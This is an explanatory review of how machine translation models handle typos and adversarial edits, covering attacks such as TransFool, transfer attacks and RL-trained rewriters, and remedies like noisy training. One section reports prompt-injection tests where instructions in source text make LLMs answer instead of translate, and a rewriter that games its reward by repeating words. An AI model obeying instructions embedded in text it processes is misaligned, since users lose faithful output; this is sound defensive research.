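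*GLARE* (2026) tests spelling errors, such as "kitchn" and "chiar", which the earlier tests left out. Its model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, wrote matching queries for 79.6% of the misspelled questions but only 42.6% of the questions with missing words. Deleting words, like deleting letters in the ByT5 test, can remove information that no model could recover.

The evidence on newer encoder-decoder models is thinner. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) tested mT5 models with 300 million to 13 billion parameters on real typing errors, and the largest was the most robust. But this result is an average over several datasets, so it doesn't show how size affects robustness for summaries, written answers or queries. None of the studies described here compares T5 models of several sizes on clean and misspelled versions of the same documents.

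T5-style models can at least learn to correct single words. *KeySense* (2026), a study of touchscreen typing, tested whether models could recover the word a person had meant to type. Versions of FLAN-T5, a T5 model trained to follow instructions, did better than decoder-only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which often wrote more than the one word requested. Without training on the task, larger versions of FLAN-T5 were more accurate than smaller ones.

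## Can deliberate attacks still defeat large translators?

Deliberate attacks still worked on large language models in 2024. A plain instruction in the source text made general-purpose models answer a question instead of translating it about 46% of the time. Word changes found by search also lower the scores of commercial translators, but much of that drop comes from the change in the source rather than from translation mistakes. There is little evidence on the leading models of 2026, because the newest attacks either change the meaning of the source or target small translators.

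### The average and the worst case

Random typos measure average damage, but two models with the same average can have very different worst cases. The sentence "The doctor will call on Monday" allows 17 swaps of neighbouring letters. If model A loses 2 points from every swap, while model B loses 34 points from one swap and nothing from the other 16, both lose 2 points on average and appear equally robust to random swaps. An attacker who tries all 17 swaps can lower model A's score by 2 points and model B's by 34.

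The attacker doesn't have to try everything. If a share q of the possible edits causes a serious failure, the chance of finding at least one in k random tries is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 1%, a single typo causes a failure 1% of the time, but an attacker has a 63% chance of finding a failure in 100 tries and a 95% chance in 300. So although GPT-3.5 lost less than half a COMET point from swapped letters, a few swaps could still ruin a sentence. Peters and Martins measured averages and did not search for such swaps.

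### TransFool's fluent edits

Readers can easily spot swapped letters, so Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, looked for word replacements that leave a fluent sentence. The attack is white-box and, like Seq2Sick, moves the source vectors along the gradient and projects them back to real tokens. The quantity it minimises is

L = L_adv + 20 × L_sim + 1.8 × L_LM

- L_adv is the average log-probability of the correct words of the translation. Lowering it makes those words less likely.
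- L_sim is the average distance between the original tokens and their replacements, which is one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors in a language model. Unchanged tokens have a distance of zero.
- L_LM is the average negative log-probability of the edited sentence under the same language model. It is low for fluent text.

In a 20-token sentence, replacing one token with a similar one at a distance of 0.3 adds 20 × 0.3 / 20 = 0.3 to L. Replacing two tokens with unrelated ones, each at a distance of 0.9, adds 1.8, so the search makes such edits only if they harm the translation much more.

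The search stops when the translation's BLEU score falls to 40% of its original value, or after 500 steps. An attack counts as successful if BLEU falls below half. These are the success rates against Marian, a family of fairly light translation models, and mBART50, a larger multilingual model:

| Translation from English into | Marian | mBART50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French | 69.4% | 60.7% |
| German | 69.5% | 62.9% |
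| Chinese | 73.8% | 57.5% |

Seq2Sick, adapted to the same goal, succeeded on 24% to 36% of sentences, and Michel and colleagues' nearest-neighbour attack on 27% to 39%.

The success rule exaggerates the damage because it compares the translation of the altered sentence with the reference for the original. The English sentences in the French test average 27 words, and the attack on Marian changed about 14% of the tokens, or roughly four words. Suppose a 27-word translation matches its reference perfectly, and four scattered words then change because the source did. Each changed word breaks up to four of the four-word sequences that BLEU counts, and the score falls from 100 to about 57, a 43% loss, even though the model made no mistake. The average loss in the French test was 57%, so a large part of it could come from correct translation of the changed words. The chrF score, which is less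 sensitive to single words, fell by only 23%.

One published example contains both kinds of change. In the source sentence, Oregon is the most eager state and is enlisting 5,000 drivers in the country's biggest experiment. The attack changed "Oregon" to "Quebec". The French output correctly names Quebec but omits "the most eager" and translates "is enlisting" as "has".

Sadrizadeh and colleagues used round-trip translation to check that the model was at fault. The similarity between a sentence and its reconstruction, measured by the neural score BLEURT, fell from 0.81 for the original sentences to 0.73 for the edited ones. This suggests a real decline, but a much smaller one than the drop in BLEU. Some of the decline may come from the second model, which had to translate unusual sentences back.

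They also showed raters the edited English sentence with the model's French translation and a human translation of the original sentence. The raters scored the human translation higher, even though it translated a slightly different sentence. But the raters did not make the same comparison for unedited sentences, where they might also have preferred the human translation.

The edits preserve meaning only loosely. Raters scored their similarity to the original at 68 out of 100 on average, which the rating guide describes as roughly equivalent with some different details. A changed detail can matter a lot, as with Oregon and Quebec.

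### Attacking through another model

An attacker rarely has the parameters of a commercial translator, but can search for harmful edits on a public model and then try them on the commercial one. Sadrizadeh and colleagues ran the gradient search on Marian and sent each edited sentence to mBART50, stopping when mBART50's BLEU score fell far enough. This table compares three attacks on mBART50 from English to French. The last is the word-replacement attack of Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the round-trip measure.

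| Attack | Access to mBART50 | Success | Tokens changed | Queries per sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TransFool, direct | Parameters | 60.7% | 10.6% | – |
| TransFool, through Marian | Translations only | 70.2% | 17.1% | 27 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Translations only | 56.2% | 31.3% | 1,423 |

The indirect attack succeeded more often than the direct one, which is surprising because the indirect attacker has less information. But it also changed over 50% more tokens, and changing more tokens lowers BLEU even when the model makes no mistake. Its higher success rate therefore doesn't show that indirect attacks are stronger.

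The public model can have a different target language from the model under attack. Edits found on an English-to-French Marian model succeeded on 64% of sentences when mBART50 translated the edited sentences into German. Sadrizadeh and colleagues conclude that the models share weaknesses, which is plausible, but the outdated reference would also produce high success rates in any language.

An attacker who has no suitable public model can train a copy of a translation service on the translations it returns, as Wallace and colleagues did in 2020. They used the copy to find harmful inputs, then used those inputs against the service. The method needs only the access that any customer has. Their attacks included a snippet of text that causes translation errors when added to any sentence, and nonsense inputs that produce malicious translations. Although nonsense has no meaning to preserve, a malicious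 translation of it is still a fault because nothing in the source justifies it.

### Google, Alibaba and Baidu

The attack in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* learns much less about its target. The attacker collects 50 texts and the target's outputs for them, sorts these into three clusters, and trains a classifier to predict which cluster a text belongs to. The program then replaces words with synonyms that push the classifier towards the most distant cluster. It sends the target either one edited version or five. The table gives the relative decrease in BLEU for translations from English:

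| Target language and queries | Google | Alibaba | Baidu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French, one query | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| French, five queries | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Chinese, one query | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Chinese, five queries | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

TransFool did about as much damage to Google's translations (0.21 for French and 0.41 for Chinese) but needed 12 to 18 queries.

A classifier with three clusters contains almost no information about how Google translates, so using it to choose synonyms may make little difference. The comparison doesn't include random synonyms, which could show whether the classifier helps. A correct translation of a synonym can also differ from the original reference, so some of the decrease in scores comes from such translations. Another reason for caution is that BLEU and chrF fell by almost the same amount in these tests, even for TransFool.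 When TransFool's developers attacked mBART50 in French, chrF fell less than half as much as BLEU.

The paper's abstract claims an improvement of up to 0.64 over earlier attacks. That number is the total decrease on Alibaba's Chinese translations, where an older attack also reached 0.64, though with less similar sentences.

### Searching for harder texts

The two generators of difficult texts published in 2026 don't depend on an outdated reference. Kalikman and colleagues use a beam search that never consults the translator:

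1. The program keeps 50 versions of a text. For each, it uses the gradient to shortlist 200 word changes that should lower the score from Sentinel, which predicts translation quality from the source alone. A second model rewards grammatical sentences.
2. It tries 64 changes per version, keeps the best results overall, and adds a few random ones for variety.
3. It takes the version with the worst predicted translation and runs another search that only makes the text more fluent.

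The first search turned a sentence about the Iraq Study Group's report into "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today". The second turned this into the sentence about an odd old man insulting Marta at the market, which is a new test sentence rather than an attack on the old one.

A simpler variant makes one search and replaces only whole words. Kalikman and colleagues also tried three baselines: paraphrasing the text with another model, asking a language model to choose two words to replace, and replacing two words at random. These are the xCOMET scores on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over five target languages:

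| Text | NLLB, 3.3 billion | TranslateGemma, 27 billion | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrase | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Whole-word search | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Two words chosen by a language model | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Two-stage search | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Two common words at random | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The search lowered the score of Gemini 3 Flash, a recent commercial model, so the effect is not confined to weak translators. But random words lowered the scores of all three models more than the search did. Damaging the text easily lowers scores, so the search is useful only if it produces difficult sentences that still make sense.

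It only partly succeeded at this. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the grammar of the two-stage texts at 2.4, compared with 4.0 for the originals. Their ratings of NLLB's translations fell much less, from 3.8 to 3.4, with a margin of error of about 0.3 on each, which only weakly confirms that the translations were worse.

Some of the published failures are clearly the translator's fault. In one, the edited text said that a girlfriend "outside of the video footage" laughed as she took the video. NLLB left that sentence out of its Spanish translation, though it had translated the original correctly. In a less clear case, the edited text said that certain methods "will not mince to people" with diabetes. NLLB wrote in German that the methods are not helpful, which Kalikman and colleagues count as an error. Since the English phrase has no clear meaning, a human translator might have made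 the same guess.

### Training a model to write difficult texts

An attacker can use reinforcement learning to train a model to choose harmful changes, instead of running a new search for each sentence. Zogaj and colleagues describe earlier work by Zou and colleagues, who in 2020 trained a program to edit tokens so that translations got worse while the source kept its meaning. They used actor-critic learning, in which one part of the program chooses edits and another estimates how well they will work.

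Zogaj and colleagues instead trained Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to rewrite whole texts. Their training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has the model write several versions of the same text and gives each a reward r. The advantage of version i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes versions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It needs the translators' outputs but not their parameters.

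The reward for difficulty is five times the drop in the translation's predicted quality, up to a limit of 2. Other rewards favour grammatical text and a similar length. A version also gains 0.4 points if its similarity in meaning to the original is at least 0.70, and loses 0.4 if it is lower. Falling below this threshold therefore lowers the reward by 0.8 points, which the model can recover by reducing the predicted quality by another 0.16. Zogaj and colleagues chose this loose rule because a stricter one led the model to make only minimal edits.

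In one example, the original describes "another valiant attempt to flog poshness to the little people" ("flog" is British slang for "sell"). The rewrite has "another swell shot at slumming it with the common folk". Selling luxury to ordinary people is different from pretending to live like them. The rewrites are therefore better evidence that idioms are hard to translate than that small edits break translators.

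The evidence also comes from small translators. The rewriting model was trained against the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB and an OPUS model, and people rated only NLLB's translations. The rewrites' effect on a large language model's translations is unknown.

### Is the reward model the one that fails?

A rewriting model is rewarded based on a score, so it can succeed by finding texts that the score misjudges. This happened in training against Sentinel, where the model learned to join several sentences into one very long one. Sentinel's score fell, but COMET's did not.

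Training against COMET worked better at first. Ten native speakers of German rated translations of 50 original texts and their rewrites from 1 to 100:

| Text | Grammar of the English | Naturalness of the English | Quality of the translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 69.8 | 67.1 | 56.5 |
| Rewrite before training | 74.8 | 64.4 | 57.6 |
| Rewrite after training | 67.1 | 60.0 | 41.3 |

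Translation quality fell by 15 points, so the trained model fooled the translator and not only COMET. Bad English alone can't explain the translator's failures, because grammar fell by less than 3 points.

This holds only for the version trained for 2,000 steps, which Zogaj and colleagues selected. With more training, the scores kept falling but the texts became useless. By step 3,000, the model had rewritten a remark about Guinness beer as "high-five" repeated many times, and COMET rated the translations at 0.30 and 0.23. Such a text obviously cheats the reward. It may also have made the small translators fail, since repetitive input is unusual, but Zogaj and colleagues did not analyse these texts.

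### Instructions inside the source

Language models may obey an instruction in the text they should translate, a weakness that conventional translators mostly lack. Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, tested this with 817 factual questions, each preceded by an instruction to answer the question instead of translating it. The model should translate both the instruction and the question, so answering is a clear failure. The attacker needs no gradients or search.

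BLEU can miss this failure. For a question about which movies Australia still bans for being offensive, a good translation scored 23 because it used "films" and "offensiveness" where the reference used other words. An answer saying that Australia bans no such movies scored 39 because it shared more words with the reference. Sun and Miceli-Barone therefore counted the outputs that ended in a question mark, because every correct translation should end in one.

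Greater size sometimes made models more likely to obey:

| Models | Parameters | Resistance to the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 and InstructGPT | 350 million to 175 billion | From English to German and French, best at a middle size, then much worse |
| Llama 2 | 7 to 70 billion | Into English, worse with size |
| Llama 2, with one example translation | 7 to 70 billion | Better with size, or worst at the middle size |
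| Llama 2-chat | 7 to 70 billion | Worst at the middle size |
| T5 and FLAN-T5 | 61 million to 3 billion | No clear trend |

A small model may resist only because it doesn't understand the instruction. But size isn't decisive. Two later GPT-3.5 models resisted much better than the largest GPT-3, which the paper treats as the same size, and a single example translation in the prompt removed the harmful trend in Llama 2.

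Sun and Miceli-Barone also report that models are more easily distracted when the source is in English. Their averages suggest that this is mostly a general weakness in translating questions from English. From English to German, the share of outputs with a question mark fell from 73.1% without the instruction to 48.6% with it. From German to English, it fell slightly more, from 90.4% to 62.9%. The two averages cover different models because the T5 models were tested only on translation from English.

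In a follow-up, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, tested the systems at that year's WMT conference. GPT-4o mini judged whether each output was a translation, an answer or something else. The table shows the share of answers:

| Systems | Question alone | With a plain instruction | With a disguised instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
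| General-purpose language models | 6% | 46% | 39% |
| Language models trained for translation | 6% | 26% | 31% |
| Commercial translation services | 7% | 14% | 32% |
| Other designs | 6% | 22% | 30% |

Training for translation helped models resist the plain instruction, and commercial services resisted it best. Disguising the instruction as a new task removed most of their advantage.

Some of these "answers" are probably the judge's errors. The judge found answers even among the plain questions, and the "other designs" include conventional translators, which are not trained to answer questions. That group also contained weak systems, whose output the judge accepted as a translation only 62% of the time without an attack.

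Systems that translated ordinary questions better also tended to resist the attacks better, but translation quality accounted for only 14% of the variation. The general-purpose models in the test included GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. These were all several generations old by late 2026, so the rates may be quite different now.

Researchers still guard against the problem. The translation prompt in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tells the model to treat the source strictly as text and not to follow any instructions in it. The model still reads both this rule and the conflicting instruction in the source, and has to prioritize the rule.

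## Which remedies worked, and are they still needed?

Training a translation model on misspelled text makes it much better at translating such text. In *OpusCleaner and OpusTrainer, open source toolkits for training Machine Translation*, Bogoychev, van der Linde and colleagues (2023) report that four typing errors per sentence lowered one French-to-English model's score by 10 BLEU points, while a version with typos in its training data lost only about 2. The training text for both models came from a pool of about 410 million sentence pairs, so a large amount of ordinary text was not enough to make the first one robust. The strongest language models seem to have little to gain from such remedies, but small translation models that run inside a web browser still benefit, and so do models for languages with little training text.

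### Training on misspelled text

The usual method damages the source side of the training pairs and leaves the translations alone. Belinkov and Bisk tried it with charCNN, the model that computes a vector for each word from its letters. The table shows BLEU scores on clean text and on text with natural errors:

| Errors in the training text | French, clean | French, natural errors | German, clean | German, natural errors |
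| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.54 | 17.42 | 34.79 | 14.02 |
| Full scrambling and keyboard typos | 39.23 | 18.71 | 32.03 | 15.59 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 36.00 | 25.79 | 34.59 |
| All three | 36.97 | 31.77 | 31.29 | 31.60 |

Training on synthetic errors alone barely helped models handle natural ones. Each model mainly learned to handle the kinds of errors it had seen. For example, a French model trained on keyboard typos scored 38.88 on keyboard typos but 1.08 on fully scrambled words.

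Models trained on natural errors scored far better, but on an easy test. The training and test texts used the same list of misspellings, with fewer than three per word on average, so most of the misspellings in the test had already appeared in training. A model could learn "Tud" as a second spelling of "Tut" without learning anything about misspellings in general. The list probably also explains why the model trained only on natural errors did so badly on clean French. Belinkov and Bisk replaced every listed word, so that model's training data never included the correct spellings of words that make up about 40% of the text.

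Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, came to the opposite conclusion about synthetic errors. They left 60% of the training tokens correct and gave each of the others a random deletion, insertion, substitution or swap. They never trained on natural errors, but tested on ones from largely the same collections that Belinkov and Bisk had used:

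| Source language | Tokens misspelled in the test | Trained on clean text | Trained with synthetic errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| German | 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 |
| German | 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 |
| German | 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 |
| French | 53.7% | 11.48 | 19.43 |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.64 | 18.91 |

At the highest noise level, training on synthetic errors recovered half of the points lost in German. It lowered scores on clean text by less than one point in every language.

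### Why did the two studies disagree?

The German tests are the easiest to compare, because natural errors altered about 40% of the tokens in both. Training on synthetic errors gained 1.6 points in Belinkov and Bisk's test and 10.9 in Karpukhin and colleagues'. The designs differed in at least four ways:

- **Kinds of error.** Belinkov and Bisk's mixture reordered or replaced letters but never removed or added one. Karpukhin and colleagues' mixture did both.
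- **Amount.** Belinkov and Bisk damaged nearly every word. Karpukhin and colleagues left most words alone, so their model could usually use correct neighbouring words to interpret a misspelled one.
- **Variety.** Belinkov and Bisk made one damaged copy of the training text and reused it. Karpukhin and colleagues drew new errors on every pass through the data, so their model saw many more misspellings of each word.
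- **Architecture.** Both models built word vectors from letters, but Belinkov and Bisk's was a recurrent network and Karpukhin and colleagues' was a Transformer.

Only the kinds of error have been tested separately. Karpukhin and colleagues trained German models with one type of error, then with all but one of the four types. For comparison, a model trained without these errors scored 12.49 BLEU on the heavily misspelled test, and one trained with all four types scored 23.34.

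| Type of error | Only this type | All types except this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Without deletions, the gain shrank from 10.9 points to 2.5, close to Belinkov and Bisk's 1.6. Missing letters were also common among Belinkov and Bisk's natural German errors. The lack of deletions therefore probably explains most of the disagreement, though the amount and variety of errors may matter too. Training Karpukhin and colleagues' Transformer on Belinkov and Bisk's mixture, with nothing else changed, would be a good test.

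Even the successful mixture made little difference on the Reddit comments in MTNT. The score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 from English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 from French to English. We should expect this from the German results, where training on errors gained only 0.2 points when 2.4% of the tokens were misspelled, close to the rate in MTNT's English comments. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that many unusual spellings on Reddit are conventions, such as "catho" for "catholique", which random letter errors are unlikely to produce.

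Bogoychev and colleagues had more success because their test set contained many typos. Adding typos to the training text raised the test score from 29.7 to 36.7. A program made the typos in both texts, so the gain on real errors would probably be smaller. Putting some training sentences in capitals or title case also raised the score on a test set entirely in capitals, from 21.2 to 34.5.

### Adversarial training

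Adversarial training replaces random errors with the ones that harm the current model most. If x is the source, x̂ the attacked source and y the correct translation, Michel and colleagues trained their model to minimise

L′(x, y) = (1 − α) NLL(x, y) + α NLL(x̂, y)

Negative log-likelihood (NLL), −log p(y | x), is the usual training loss. The weight α sets how much the attacked sentence counts toward the total loss. If the loss is 20 on the clean sentence and 30 on the attacked one, an α of 0.5 gives a combined loss of 25. When α is 1, the model trains only on attacked sentences.

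The attack has to run at every training step, because the most harmful edits change as the model learns. To save time, Michel and colleagues chose three edits from a single gradient calculation instead of recalculating after each one. Training then took less than twice as long as usual. The table shows the results for their word-based recurrent French-to-English model. The last column is the percentage of chrF lost when an attacker swaps letters.

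| Attack used in training | α | chrF on clean text | Loss under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 55.67 | 23.60% |
| Swapped letters | 0.5 | 55.88 | 16.08% |
| Swapped letters | 1 | 55.60 | 15.72% |
| Any word | 0.5 | 55.55 | 24.92% |
| Any word | 1 | 53.39 | 25.67% |

Training on swapped letters cut the loss by a third without harming clean translation, but training on unrestricted word replacements made the model slightly more vulnerable to swaps. Those replacements often change the meaning of the source while the training translation stays the same, so the model learns to mistranslate. For example, it may have to translate "building do this?" as "Why do this?"

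The gain may not carry over to other models. A word-based model receives the same unknown-word marker for every swapped word, so the training may mainly have taught it to guess an unknown word from its context. Michel and colleagues did not repeat the training with a subword model.

At Google, Cheng and colleagues (a different team from the one behind Seq2Sick) altered the decoder's input (the earlier words of the translation) as well as the source. Their method works as follows:

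1. Use the gradient to replace some source words with harmful alternatives that a language model considers plausible.
2. Use the attention weights to find which words of the translation depend most on the changed source words.
3. Replace some of those words in the decoder's input, also with plausible but harmful alternatives.
4. Train the model to produce the original, correct translation anyway.

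The added loss is −log p(y | x′, z′), where x′ is the altered source and z′ is the altered decoder input. For example, the decoder might receive "Der Anwalt" (the lawyer) instead of "Der Arzt" (the doctor) and still have to continue with "ruft", just as it has to continue after a mistake in real use. The alterations added at most 20% to the training time.

The method improved translation even without any noise. A large Transformer's score from English to German rose from 28.40 to 30.01. From Chinese to English, Cheng and colleagues also tested sources in which they had replaced some words with similar ones:

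| Words replaced | Ordinary Transformer | With altered source and decoder input | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 44.59 | 46.95 | 2.36 |
| 5% | 41.54 | 44.20 | 2.66 |
| 10% | 38.84 | 41.71 | 2.87 |
| 15% | 35.71 | 39.89 | 4.18 |

More than half of the lead at 15% was there on clean text, so the method improved translation in general at least as much as robustness. Altering only the decoder's input raised the clean score to 46.26, compared with 45.23 for altering only the source. Cheng and colleagues did not run this comparison on noisy text, so it doesn't show which alteration makes the model more robust. They also did not test misspellings.

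### Does robustness carry over to other languages?

Pan, Supryadi and Xiong (2023), in *Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?*, found that training a multilingual translator on errors in one language also protects the others to a limited extent. They trained Transformers to translate several languages into English and put letter errors only in the French sources. The last column of the table, calculated from their BLEU scores, shows how much of the damage from letter errors this training undid.

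| Source language | Clean text | Letter errors | Letter errors, after training on noisy French | Share of loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 41.9 | 24.2 | 37.9 | 77% |
| German | 36.5 | 23.8 | 26.2 | 19% |
| Spanish | 42.2 | 27.7 | 31.2 | 24% |
| Italian | 39.2 | 25.8 | 29.1 | 25% |
| Arabic | 31.9 | 22.8 | 25.3 | 27% |
| Japanese | 16.8 | 14.8 | 15.6 | 40% |
| Chinese | 21.1 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 88% |

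German, Spanish, Italian and Arabic recovered about a quarter of their losses or slightly less. The percentages for Japanese and Chinese mean little, because letter errors lowered their scores by only 2.0 and 0.8 points respectively.

Pan and colleagues conclude that robustness to letter errors transfers more easily between related languages, because BLEU rose by a larger percentage for German, Spanish and Italian than for Japanese and Chinese. The evidence is weak, since BLEU can't rise much for a language if the errors lowered it only a little. Arabic, which is unrelated to French, recovered a slightly larger share of its lost BLEU than the three European languages did.

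Robustness carried over better when the source language stayed the same. When only the English sources of the English-to-French training pairs contained errors, the score for translating misspelled English into Japanese rose from 9.6 to 12.2, recovering about half of the drop the errors had caused. This is unsurprising, because the encoder had already learned to handle misspelled English.

### Changing how the model reads text

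Developers can also change how the model receives words, instead of adding errors to the training text. The easiest change is to vary how the tokenizer splits words during training. "Doctor" might be one token in one pass and "doc" + "tor" in the next, so the model gets used to seeing words in pieces. In Bogoychev and colleagues' tests, this raised the score on text with typos from 29.6 to only 30.5 and lowered the score on clean text from 40 to 39. Varying the splits helps far less than training on typos.

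Belinkov and Bisk's meanChar model ignores letter order. It represents each word by the average of its letters' vectors, so "noise" and "iones" have the same representation. It scored 34.26 on French whether or not the words were scrambled, compared with 42.54 for charCNN on clean text. But it scored only 12.58 on natural errors, and its Czech score was below 4 even on clean text. Ignoring letter order protects only against reordering, and it discards information needed to translate a language with many word endings.

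*Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations* (Salesky, Etter and Post, 2021) describes a model that translates from images of text. A program draws the sentence as a greyscale image and cuts it into overlapping slices. A small image-processing network turns each slice into a vector, and an ordinary Transformer translates from those vectors. A misspelling changes only the slices that contain it, whereas in a subword model it can change every token in the word.

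Without any training on errors, the image model scored 25.9 BLEU on German with permuted letters, compared with 1.9 for a subword model. Replacing Russian letters with Latin ones that look the same hardly affected the image model's score, while the subword model's fell towards zero. On clean text, the image model scored at most 1.3 points below the subword model in any of seven languages.

The results on natural noise were less impressive:

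| Test | Subword | Character | Image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit, French to English | 26.4 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Reddit, Japanese to English | 4.3 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| German to English | 18.2 | 20.7 | 20.4 |
| Patents, Russian to English | 9.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 |

The image model beat both others only on the Japanese and Russian tests, where scores were so low that none of the models was much use. The Russian patents do contain the kind of error the image model handles best, since about 3% of their characters come from outside the Cyrillic alphabet. At its usual settings, the image model took about twice as long to train as the subword model, a drawback similar to ByT5's.

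### Correcting the source first

A spelling corrector repairs the text before the translator reads it, so it works even with a commercial model that users can't retrain. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins tested two correctors. JamSpell, a simple program that looks at three words at a time, corrects more than 10,000 tokens per second on a laptop. The other, a 1.2-billion-parameter mT5 model that they trained to correct English misspellings, is much slower.

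JamSpell and mT5 both repaired heavily damaged text well. When every English word contained two swapped letters, the text's chrF similarity to the original was 40.0. JamSpell raised it to 75.5 and mT5 to 85.8. Dropped letters were harder for JamSpell, which raised the similarity only from 47.0 to 63.5, while mT5 reached 83.2.

Correction helped weaker translators more. When at least half of the words contained errors, correction with mT5 raised the English-to-French COMET score of OPUS, the small single-pair translator, by more than 40 points. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5's score fell slightly. If a translator already translates a misspelling such as "doctro" correctly, a corrector adds nothing there and can still change a correct word elsewhere into a wrong one.

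On clean text, correction was almost harmless. It cost at most 0.11 COMET points with mT5 and less than half a point with JamSpell. On Reddit comments, it made every translator worse. These are the COMET scores from English to French:

| Translator | No correction | JamSpell | mT5 | Best of the three for each sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPUS | 77.51 | 76.42 | 76.41 | 78.65 |
| NLLB | 79.20 | 78.09 | 77.88 | 80.11 |
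| Tower | 80.65 | 79.17 | 79.34 | 81.59 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.33 | 79.68 | 80.16 | 82.16 |

Peters and Martins attribute the harm to the correctors' training on other kinds of text. Few words in the comments are misspelled, so a corrector has few errors to fix but many names and slang words it can wrongly change. With Tower as the translator, correcting the comments with mT5 improved 29% of the translations and worsened 35%, while JamSpell improved 9% and worsened 24%.

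The last column of the table shows the score from always choosing the best of the three versions. That choice requires the human translation, so it can't be made in practice, but the result suggests that a corrector that skipped sentences better left unchanged would help a little. For OPUS, further training on Reddit comments worked better still (79.37).

### Who still needs these remedies?

Correcting ordinary typing errors is probably not worthwhile for users of strong commercial language models. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with correction, and newer models are unlikely to need it more. Retraining is rarely an option. Peters and Martins note that training on errors gets more expensive as models grow, and that a new way of processing text can't be added to a model after pretraining. None of these remedies was designed to stop a model from following instructions in the source text, which may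 contain no spelling errors.

It is less clear whether smaller open language models still need these remedies. Liu and colleagues found that typing errors still lower the scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters, especially in Hindi. Training on errors might help these models, but the experiments above tested it only on conventional translators.

The case for training on noisy text is stronger for small translators that run on a user's own device. Mozilla's *Training Pipeline* describes the models that translate web pages inside the Firefox browser, which have to be small and fast. Mozilla first trains a larger "teacher" model, then trains a small "student" on the teacher's translations. Mozilla's documentation page *OpusTrainer* explains that both models train on text with added typos, capitals, emojis and random symbols. The program makes new errors on every pass, as Karpukhin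 and colleagues' did. In workshop slides, Mozilla (2025) still listed typos among the problems that this training should handle.

Mozilla leaves the errors out when it trains a third model, which translates in the opposite direction to produce extra training data. That model's input is clean text, so Mozilla prefers quality to robustness. The documentation says this choice is based mostly on intuition and could change. Developers still use the remedy, then, but the documentation doesn't show how much it improves their models. The best available guide is the 7-point improvement that Bogoychev and colleagues achieved with the same software, although their models were larger than a browser translator.

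Languages with little training text may need the remedies most. Chaoui and Khoury (2025), in *Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French*, trained a translator for Coptic, the last stage of the Egyptian language, on Bible verses. Coptic manuscripts are often damaged, and programs that read them confuse similar letters. To imitate this, they gave each letter in a damaged verse a 10% chance of becoming a similar-looking one, a 2% chance of disappearing and a 2% chance of changing places with its neighbour. These are the COMET scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for their best model, which has 248 million parameters:

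| Damaged verses in training | Clean test | Half of the test verses damaged | All test verses damaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.731 | 0.650 | 0.579 |
| 10% | 0.733 | 0.695 | 0.665 |
| 50% | 0.723 | 0.698 | 0.683 |
| 100% | 0.719 | 0.702 | 0.688 |

The test errors followed the same rules as the training errors, so gains on real manuscripts would probably be smaller. Chaoui and Khoury recommend damaging 50% of the training verses as a compromise. But damaging 10% brought almost four fifths of the largest gain on fully damaged text without hurting performance on clean text, so 10% looks like the better choice unless most of the manuscripts are in poor condition.
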